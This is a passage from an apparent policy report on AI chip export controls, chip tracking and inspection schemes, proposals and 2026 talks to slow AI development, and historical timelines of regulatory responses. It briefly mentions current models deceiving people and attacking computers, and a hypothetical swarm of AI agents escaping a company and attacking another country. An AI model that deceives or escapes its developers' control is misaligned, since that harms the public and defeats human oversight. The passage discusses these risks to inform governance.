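| The H20, designed to fit the 2023 limits | November 2023 | April 2025, lifted that summer | 1 year 5 months |
| Renting chips in other countries | March 2023 | November 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
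| Smuggling, which location checks might detect | June 2023 | December 2027, if the Chip Security Act passes this month | 4 years 6 months |

The government had the legal power to act on rented chips all along, but for more than three years it was unwilling to accept fewer sales by American companies.

### Whether the controls work

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Analysts thought Nvidia legally sold China about a million H20s that year, with the combined processing power of roughly 150,000 H100s. If the middle estimate is right and most smuggled chips were H100s, smugglers supplied almost as much processing power as Nvidia's legal sales did. At the low end of the range,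 they supplied less than a tenth as much.

Criminal cases suggest the low end is too low. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). A server with eight advanced chips costs around $300,000 to $400,000, so $2.5 billion would buy at least 50,000 chips. The allegations may be false, but they concern only one case.

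China still has far less compute than the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified was in the United States and about 15% in China. The clusters it knew of made up only 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners had become more secretive, so China's real share could be higher. The 15% also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

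Epoch AI also found that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If effective compute grows fivefold each year, a country with a fifth as much compute and equally good algorithms would be a year behind. Chinese developers have done better than that, perhaps because they rent chips abroad, learn from published research and train on the outputs of American models. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence think the two countries are moving toward parity and that China could lead in language models by 2030, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026).

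It's hard to say how much of the gap the controls caused, because American companies were ahead before October 2022 and had more money. The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. He said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

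The main argument against the controls is that they give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. He wanted to sell more chips there, but Huawei and other Chinese companies have gained customers. Estimates of their output differ. A Commerce Department official said in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while some analysts expected several times as many.

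In the long run, access to chipmaking machines matters more than access to chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, and that people close to the project thought it could produce working chips by about 2030. If they are right, the controls could hold for most of a five-year takeoff that began in 2026 but would become much less effective in the second half of a ten-year one. An agreement that relied on withholding chips from countries that refused to join would weaken at the same time.

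### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Exporters of nuclear equipment faced a similar problem in 1974. On 18 May, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in April 1975, 11 months after the test. By September 1977 the group had grown to fifteen and agreed on common guidelines, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published in February 1978. The process took about 2 years and 10 months from the first meeting to publication. Putting the guidelines into effect then took little time because each member applied them through its own export laws.

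The suppliers could move quickly because they didn't need their customers' consent. Each also feared losing sales to the others if it acted alone, so common rules helped them all. Chip controls raise the same fear, but the United States eased it by threatening to use its own law against foreign factories.

The 1978 guidelines covered equipment made for nuclear work but not ordinary industrial machines that a weapons programme could also use. Iraq bought many such machines in the 1980s. The group did not meet between 1978 and 1991, and it closed this gap with a list of dual-use goods in 1992, after the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's programme. In 2008 the members exempted India from their main condition for nuclear sales, largely because the United States wanted closer relations with it. Commercial and diplomatic interests can therefore weaken a supplier agreement even after decades of success.

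A new group of suppliers began to form in November 2026, when the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI technology and its supply chains from China. InternetUA, citing the Financial Times, lists these nine governments, but Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) counts ten. Neither Taiwan, home of TSMC, nor the Netherlands, home of ASML, is among the nine, though American officials expected the Dutch to sign the following week.

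According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. It resembles the nuclear suppliers' London meeting of 1975 more than their guidelines of 1978. If its members took as long as the suppliers did, they would have common export rules in September 2029. They could probably move faster, since the Netherlands and Japan restricted chip-making machines within 11 months of the American rule. The MATCH Act would give them only 150 days.

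### Bans, registers and new chips

A sales ban can take effect sooner than any other control on compute. Officials need a list of banned products and an agency with the power to enforce it. Sellers who want to stay in business then carry out most of the ban themselves by refusing prohibited sales. However, a ban doesn't restrict chips that have already been delivered or reveal how buyers use them.

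A register of chips and large data centres would take longer, probably a year or two. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report large computing clusters within 90 days. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip a unique number, recording each change of owner, and sending auditors to check a random sample. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department decide whether to set up a register.

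That version gives the department a year to require basic checks on exported chips, which could be audits, statements from the owner or electronic signals. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the first draft allowed only 180 days. She also points out that the audits are "periodic", so a buyer who knew the date could bring missing chips back for the day. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for this reason. The bill gives the department up to two years to study stronger features and two more to require them, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030.

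Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if a government let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory and using cameras to show that none leave a declared site, instead of searching for secret data centres. It warns that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors might then have to monitor centres with only a few thousand chips, which would require far more staff.

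A trusted server can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. If it replies that quickly to a server in Singapore, it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive early. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the method fails if someone extracts that key and puts it into another machine near the server.

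The chip industry disagrees, at least in public, about whether this is practical. In March 2026 its American trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. Three companies that support the bill sell location technology, so they are not neutral either.

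Nvidia's conduct suggests that Foster is right about basic tracking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that can indicate which country a chip is in. On 30 November 2026 it said that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. Software can run on chips already installed, so the build time could be months. Software tracking would be weaker than protection built into the chip, because a smuggler can disconnect a machine or tamper with its software. The chip would then stop reporting, and Nvidia would at least know which customer to ask about it.

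Limiting what a chip can do is harder than locating it. Designers could let small groups of chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips, which could run a model that answers users' questions but could not usefully join a large training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes chips built not to exceed a set number of calculations, or to stop working unless someone renews their licence. These limits have to withstand tampering by the chip's owner, who may be a government with good engineers and unlimited access to the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one secure add-on processor in less than two years, but that most of the methods they review need years of research.

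### How long the old chips last

A feature in new chips is of limited use while most of the world's compute lacks it. The delay depends on how fast the stock grows. Suppose that from a certain date every new chip has the feature, and that owners keep all their old chips. If total compute multiplies by *g* each year, then after *t* years

*share of compute with the feature = 1 − 1/gᵗ*

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. At that rate, if every new chip had the feature, chips with it would make up half of that computing power ten months after they began shipping. Before that, the table allows two years for design and testing and one for starting manufacture, which is optimistic for a feature that has to withstand a government's attempts to defeat it.

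| Years after work begins | Share of installed compute with the feature |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 6 | 92% |

The share of compute with the feature would therefore pass half during the fourth year and reach nine-tenths shortly before the end of the sixth. With growth of 3.3 times a year, it would reach nine-tenths about ten months earlier. Any chips that Chinese factories made without the feature would delay both dates.

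An agreement to stop the growth of compute would delay the feature's spread much more. If the stock stayed constant and owners replaced a fifth of their original chips each year, the share with the feature would reach half after two and a half years of deliveries instead of ten months, and nine-tenths after four and a half years. A government that wanted both a freeze and safer chips would have to pay owners to replace working hardware or fit the old chips with an extra processor.

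Covering nine-tenths of compute would not stop a government determined to cheat. If the old chips had the computing power of 20 million H100s, a government that hid a thousandth of that power would have the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, more than the 16,000 that Meta used in 2024 to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Hidden chips would also become more useful every year as algorithms improved, so inspectors would have to find and count old chips long before new chips had built-in reporting.

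## Agreements to slow AI development: the proposals and the talks of 2026

Export controls slow only one country, and that country has a strong reason to evade them. An agreement to slow AI would limit both the United States and China, so each would gain something by keeping it and by checking that the other did too. In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies asked for a slower pace, the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at three meetings, and researchers worked out in detail what an agreement might contain. As of 5 December, neither government had agreed to slow any AI development.

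### The companies ask for a slower pace

The first appeal came from employees of frontier AI companies. In late July, more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter urging the US government to support international work on the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The letter popularised the word "pacing", which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears.

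On 12 September Amodei published the essay in which he promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic. He also called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman agreed the same day, as did Elon Musk, whose company rents data centre capacity to Anthropic (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). OpenAI had said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

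In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because nobody could say what they would do with the time. He writes that trying to make that year's models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can now study how this happens and how to prevent it. He thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

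He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with their governments' help where antitrust law gets in the way. The United States and its allies would then approach authoritarian governments. Huamani and Chan describe four agreements he has in mind, from easiest to hardest:

1. Governments ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
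2. They test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. They set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. They substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or pause it.

Amodei argues that countries would lose little strategic advantage under a speed limit on AI development. He compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left both sides able to retaliate. The comparison holds only if a small lead stays small. A country with 1,000 missiles can deter one with 1,200, but if AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could become decisive. Governments would then worry far more about minor cheating than they did with missiles.

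### The White House and Beijing

President Trump showed little interest in slowing AI development. In September he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September left safety mostly to the companies. Basu notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that the accord refers only vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed it but called it just "a start".

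In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). Majorities in both parties thought it was too fast.

Talks with China had begun before the companies' appeal. When Trump visited China in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials planned to hold the first such dialogue under the Trump administration before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)).

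Xi said in Washington that AI should always remain under human control. On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) reports that the two sides would also set up a communication channel for AI, which Amodei describes as a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it could help if a swarm of agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked the other, because the second government might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

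Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi repeated his call for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

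This goes further than a statement of November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work or defined what counts as a major action. Checking compliance would also be very hard, because a program that proposes a target for an officer to approve might need only a changed setting to fire by itself.

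After six months of contact, the presidents had therefore reached something close to the kind of agreement Amodei considers easiest, but with no published text or means of verification. The two governments have not announced joint tests or a speed limit. If they opened formal negotiations in January 2027 and took as long as the negotiators of the 1963 test ban, they would finish in October 2031.

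### A wait of 14 days

On 30 November Amodei announced, as a small demonstration of a speed limit, that for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

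The offer left the mathematician Olle Häggström almost speechless. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level once recursive self-improvement took off. A fourteen-day wait for each generation would total 84 days, and the legal wait that Amodei proposes would add 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits, because the company's researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

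Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a company was keeping such a promise, because it could obey the rule on the chips that auditors watched and break it on others. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every kind of slowdown has this weakness. He wants companies to report regularly how much of their compute they use for improving models, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors to check the figures.

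A government could then limit the share of compute that goes to improving models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that cuts this share from 64% to 19%. It would use most of the freed chips to serve customers, so they would keep earning money. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosion in AI progress by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

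American companies lead Chinese ones by seven months, so if the Americans lost a year and the Chinese lost nothing, the Americans would end up five months behind. They would stay ahead only if Chinese companies lost more than five months too. Lifland and colleagues expect Chinese companies to slow down as well, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on American work, so a government that relied on this argument would risk losing its lead.

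### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed plan for an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast, since it assumes that the American government acts wisely throughout. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, said AI would develop over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios' *First look* (2026)).

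| Years | What happens to AI | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Governments declare their chips and stop new training runs for about six months | Inspectors count chips and confirm that they only run finished models |
| 2030 to 2035 | Training resumes, and capability may rise to the level of top human experts | Companies publish their algorithms, and foreign auditors work in the data centres |
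| 2035 to 2040 | Capability stays at that level while safety research continues | The same |
| From 2040 | Developers move on to superintelligence | Governments proceed once they are confident that the AI shares human aims |

The pause in 2029 gives the negotiators time to agree on permanent rules. The central rule, which the scenario calls total research transparency, requires every frontier company to publish its algorithms, so that governments can see what others are working on and discuss banning anything that looks dangerous. Companies don't publish the trained models, because anybody could then remove the safeguards.

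Publishing algorithms makes inspection simpler. If an American company's algorithms are already public, a Chinese auditor has little left to steal except the models, and can therefore look more closely at what the chips are doing. But publication also gives any secret project the best methods in the world.

The plan is meant to make both sides lose their chips if either breaks the deal. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its chips before they arrived. The United States would likewise destroy its chips in Mongolia. This would give both governments a strong reason to keep the deal. But Congress would have to let companies put some of the country's most valuable equipment next door to China, which is probably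 the least likely part of the plan.

If AI could already do a modest share of cognitive work in 2026, Plan A's takeoff would last fourteen years. A takeoff of five to ten years would put the arrival of superintelligence between 2031 and 2036, a delay of only one to six years from the scenario's date of 2030. A weaker agreement might achieve that.

The planned date of 2029 may be too late for either, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors now think AI could reach expert level before 2028. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development.

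### A treaty to stop before superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wants to stop much earlier. In November 2025 its researchers published the full text of a proposed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would be legal but monitored. People could keep using existing AI.

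The ban's size threshold would be one hundredth of the one in California's law on frontier models, so developers could not train another model on the scale of today's leading ones.

Governments would start by finding their AI chips and gathering them at declared sites, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost roughly half a million dollars, would have to be at one of these sites. The threshold is low because small clusters can do a lot given enough time, though 16 H100s would still need about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations at typical efficiency.

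In its most intrusive provision, the treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. Governments have restricted research on nuclear weapons, but AI research needs no rare material, and tens of thousands of people already know how to do it.

Supporters of the treaty and of Plan A disagree mostly about how long governments would keep to an agreement. Stopping while AI is still fairly weak makes sense if the agreement would last for decades. The AI Futures Project thinks a full stop would plausibly break down within ten years, in which case governments might do better to spend the time studying more capable AI under supervision.

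### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would have to establish how many AI chips a country has, where they are and what they are being used for. Counting is the easiest part, since auditors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. For older chips, they would compare sales records with what they found in data centres. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with the scenario, describes a system that lets the United States trace at least 98.5% of China's chips.

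At a declared site, cameras and seals would show whether any chips had been removed, and the electricity supply gives a rough check on how many the site holds.

Finding out what the chips do is harder. Inspectors could slow the connections between small groups of chips, so that the site could still serve customers but could not easily train a new model. This would be less effective now than a few years ago, because developers now train models partly on the models' own successful attempts at problems. A declared site could generate those attempts, and a hidden site could train a model on them.

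Inspectors could also rerun part of the work. The owner would keep a log of everything the chips did, and inspectors would pick entries at random and repeat those calculations on a computer that both governments trusted. If a share *f* of the entries is false and they check *n* of them,

*chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If 1% of the entries are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, however long the log is. If only 0.1% are false, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The method also depends on the log covering all the work the chips could have done in that time, because otherwise the owner could leave the forbidden work out.

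| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are | Factory and sales records, auditors at chip factories | The methods exist, but past smuggling makes the count uncertain |
| Where they are | Visits, cameras, seals, electricity use | The methods exist |
| What they are doing | Interviews and whistleblowers | Companies and governments could start quickly |
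| What they are doing | Slower connections, monitoring devices, reruns of logged work | Engineers still have to build and test most of the equipment |

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the missing monitoring technology is one to two years from ready, while Scher and Thiergart expected most methods to need years of research. Fairly crude devices might be enough to enforce a temporary stop, but a permanent system would have to protect trade secrets and withstand attacks by the government that owned the building where it was installed.

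Kokotajlo is still asking engineers to build the devices, including kits that would restrict existing chips to running finished models. If a large programme began in January 2027 and took two years, the devices would be ready in January 2029, just in time for Plan A but too late for an agreement to slow AI in 2027 or 2028. Governments that wanted to act sooner would have to rely on visits, people and electricity meters.

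### Cheating and better algorithms

Even very good inspectors would miss some chips. If China had the computing power of two million H100s and the United States could trace 98.5% of it, the untraced rest would equal 30,000 H100s, enough to train a large model. Chips in the United States could go missing too.

The danger from a secret project depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. In the early 2030s of Plan A, it would compete with declared projects that had about 65 times as much of China's computing power as it did and were still advancing. Under a treaty that stopped progress, even a slow secret project would eventually get ahead. The AI Futures Project argues against a long stop for this reason, but its own plan has the same weakness after 2035, when declared projects stop at expert level for five years. The scenario suggests that without a deal, AI could go from expert level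 to superintelligence in two months.

A secret project would also need skilled staff, who could reveal it. A 2025 study of verification by Baker, Kulp and colleagues lists protected whistleblowers and staff interviews among six ways of detecting violations, partly because these two don't depend on the monitoring devices. But whistleblowers are less likely to come forward in a country that would imprison them, so China would probably learn more about American cheating than the United States would about Chinese cheating.

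Better algorithms could defeat a limit on compute even if no one hid any chips. Algorithmic efficiency has historically improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ calculations five years into a treaty would match one that took 10²⁶ when the treaty began. If AI made the research three times as fast, this would take 20 months. Even at the historical rate, governments would have to lower the cap by about 60% every year to hold capability steady.

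The Machine Intelligence Research Institute answers this problem with its proposed ban on research. The ban would not have to stop every idea, because researchers have to test ideas on chips and the treaty would leave few chips unmonitored. Plan A lets algorithms improve in public, and regulators judge each new model by what it can do. This approach handles surprises better, but it depends on tests that evaluators are still developing.

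### What a slowdown would cost

A slower pace would also delay the benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A two-year delay would mean two more years of such deaths. Supporters of a slowdown reply that an AI disaster could kill far more people. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely such a disaster is and how much the extra time would reduce the risk. Amodei accepts a slower pace but considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

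How much an agreement would sacrifice depends a great deal on its terms. The institute's researchers concede that their treaty would forgo beneficial capabilities and hurt companies and financial markets. In Plan A, the economy still roughly doubles every year, so few people would miss the lost growth. But only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, so governments would have to deal with mass unemployment as well as expert-level AI during the supposed slowdown.

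Some critics worry more about who would control the pace. After Amodei's essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies in one country would set the limits for everyone. These concerns are reasonable for any agreement among the leading companies, since a limit on progress also protects those companies from competitors. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption to start on safety, but exemptions would still matter if companies wanted to agree on a common speed.

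Plan A tries to spread power by publishing research and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leading ones, but it cannot guarantee that officials will use what they learn. In most of the failure scenarios it describes, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies, or a leader races ahead and dares others to stop him. The treaty's drafters likewise admit that their system could give authoritarian governments new opportunities, though they think racing toward superintelligence is riskier.

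### Getting China to agree

The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Anthropic has argued a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded companies in several countries to agree. The Chinese government has sounded more willing to discuss controls than the American one, but we can infer little from that about what it would sign. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

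The AI Futures Project thinks China would accept a deal because it is behind. A Chinese leader who expected the United States to reach superintelligence first might prefer that neither country did. The law professor Peter Salib agrees that America's lead is useful, but argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will refuse a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress unless both countries accept limits.

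Amodei's proposals could run into this problem. He wants safety talks with China while the United States continues to withhold chips, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Both are probably right that China would be a harder negotiating partner if it had more chips. But a Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would get in return for slowing down. Plan A offers Chinese companies access to all the leading research, while Amodei's hardest steps so far offer mainly protection from a shared danger. The United States could offer to relax the chip controls in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was complying, which would give China something in return but would also give up the advantage that had led China to negotiate.

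### How an agreement could end

A temporary agreement needs a rule for when it ends. Governments could choose a fixed date, but AI might still be unsafe then. It would be better in principle to keep the agreement in force until developers passed a test. The institute's treaty would last until AI development could proceed safely, and Plan A allows superintelligence only after years of safety research have given governments confidence in the AI. But nobody can yet write a test for either condition. If negotiators couldn't agree on one, they would have to decide who would judge the evidence later.

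They would also have to decide what happened if the judges disagreed. If the limits expired unless both countries renewed them, either could restart the race by refusing. If the limits continued until both agreed to lift them, the country that was behind could keep them in place indefinitely. The second rule is safer, but the United States would be less likely to accept it while it was ahead. One compromise would keep the limits during a dispute for a fixed period, say a year, while an outside panel examined the evidence.

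Most people who write about slowdowns also think an agreement might collapse. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. He prefers pacing, which would let governments speed up or slow down development as their defences improved or fell behind, but complains that nobody has said what it means in practice.

If the deal collapsed, the damage would depend on how much computing power countries had built in the meantime. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.3 times a year for the first five years of Plan A, it would be 64 times as large at the end, and a country that left the deal could use its share to race. Tom Davidson has compared this stock of chips to dry tinder. Larsen accepts that building so many chips is a good idea only if inspectors can reliably see what the chips are doing and governments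 can reliably destroy them. Some supporters of a longer stop would have both countries destroy a large part of their existing chips at the start. A new race would then begin with less computing power, and governments would have some years to notice it while factories replaced the destroyed chips.

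## What made some responses fast and others slow

American nuclear operators began inspecting one another's plants about three years after an ignored warning about a faulty valve. Governments took 82 years after the first large gas attack to begin inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The table lists these two cases with the others, roughly from fastest to slowest. The total is the time from the first credible warning to the first real inspection, enforcement or use.

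| Case | Waiting time | Negotiating time | Build time | Under or over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO's nuclear inspections | About 1 year 6 months | 8 months | Up to 1 year | Under (about 3) |
| US rule on renting AI chips abroad | 3 years 8 months, including drafting | Not public | Days | Under (nearly 4) |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 11 months | 2 years 10 months | Short | Under (about 4) |
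| Inspections of American auditors | About 3 years | 8 months | About 1 year | Under (about 5) |
| Partial Test Ban | 4 years 8 months | 4 years 9 months | 11 weeks | Under (9 years 7 months) |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 7 years | 3 years | About 4 years | Over (14) |
| Montreal Protocol | About 7 years | About 6 years | Just under 2 years | Over (15) |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | About 9 years | 2 years 10 months | 5 to 6 years | Over (about 18) |
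| Inspections of Chinese auditors | About 3 years | 8 months | 20 years | Over (24) |
| Post-quantum encryption standards | 22 years | 7 years 8 months | None | Over (30) |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 30 years | 2 years 8 months | 30 years so far | Over (63 so far) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 years | 12 years | 5 years | Over (82) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Disputed | 4 years 3 months | 2 years 5 months | Depends on the warning |
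| California's SB 53 | Disputed | 1 year 8 months | 3 months | Depends on the warning |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Disputed | 4 years 8 months | 2 years 7 months so far | Unfinished |
| American and Chinese limits on AI | Disputed | Not begun | Not begun | Unfinished |

Most of the delay came before formal work began. In ten of the twelve cases with a clear first warning, the wait between that warning and the start of formal work took up nearly half of the total time or more. Only the Montreal Protocol, the encryption standards and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than five years to negotiate. So to explain why some responses were faster than others, we also need to explain why governments started when they did, not only why they finished.

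### Disasters and scandals

John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposed solutions and the political mood mostly develop separately. Change becomes likely when someone joins all three during a short "policy window", which an election or a disaster can open. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", which he defined as sudden, rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. He found that their effect depended heavily on whether an organised group was ready to use the event to press for a remedy. For example, Congress had argued over an oil pollution law for more than a decade before the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, and passed it 17 months after the spill.

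Many disasters lead to no change, or to changes the victims would not have chosen. A 2020 study of American mass shootings by Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found that state legislators introduced 15% more gun bills in the year after a shooting in their state. The shootings did not lead Democratic-controlled legislatures to pass significantly more gun laws, but Republican-controlled legislatures passed 75% more laws that loosened gun rules.

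Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that major change in the institutions of global order requires a crisis. Four of the five fastest cases in the table support a similar claim. Formal work began within a year of the accident at Three Mile Island, India's nuclear test and the collapse of Enron, and the rule on rented chips came out within days of the Nvidia scandal. The Partial Test Ban fits only partly, since its negotiators kept arguing about inspections for eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

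But governments have also acted without a disaster. Negotiators agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which Chesterman gives as an example of swift action, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. No catastrophe preceded the encryption contest, the AI Act or California's law. Bennett's rule is that disasters come first, and the exception he gives is a ban on blinding lasers, which armies had little use for. Even disasters as terrible as Hiroshima and the gas attack of 1915 did not bring inspections quickly. The first inspectors arrived 17 years after Hiroshima and 82 years after the gas attack.

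### Drafts and legal powers

A disaster speeds up a response most when somebody has already worked out what to do. After Enron, Congress took up reforms that the head of the SEC had failed to get two years earlier. The negotiators of 1963 adopted a four-year-old proposal, and Illinois copied two finished laws. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could start from a list of sensitive equipment published by another committee of exporters in 1974. INPO comes closest to an exception, because utility executives designed it after the accident, but they could staff it with people who already ran reactors.

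Prepared drafts can also go unused. Governments had recommendations for stronger nuclear inspections in 1990 but did not adopt them until the discovery of Iraq's secret programme embarrassed them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a finished text and a nearly complete monitoring network but is still not in force. Preparation explains why a response moved quickly once it began, but it does little to explain when the response began.

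An existing legal power can cut negotiating time to almost nothing. The US government used one to restrict AI chips in 2022, and members of the ozone treaty used another to tighten their limits. But officials must also be willing to use the power, and for years the Commerce Department was unwilling to use it on rented chips. OSHA has the authority to write workplace standards but still does not write them quickly, and the American law that covered Chinese audit firms had no effect on China for two decades.

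### Who could block it

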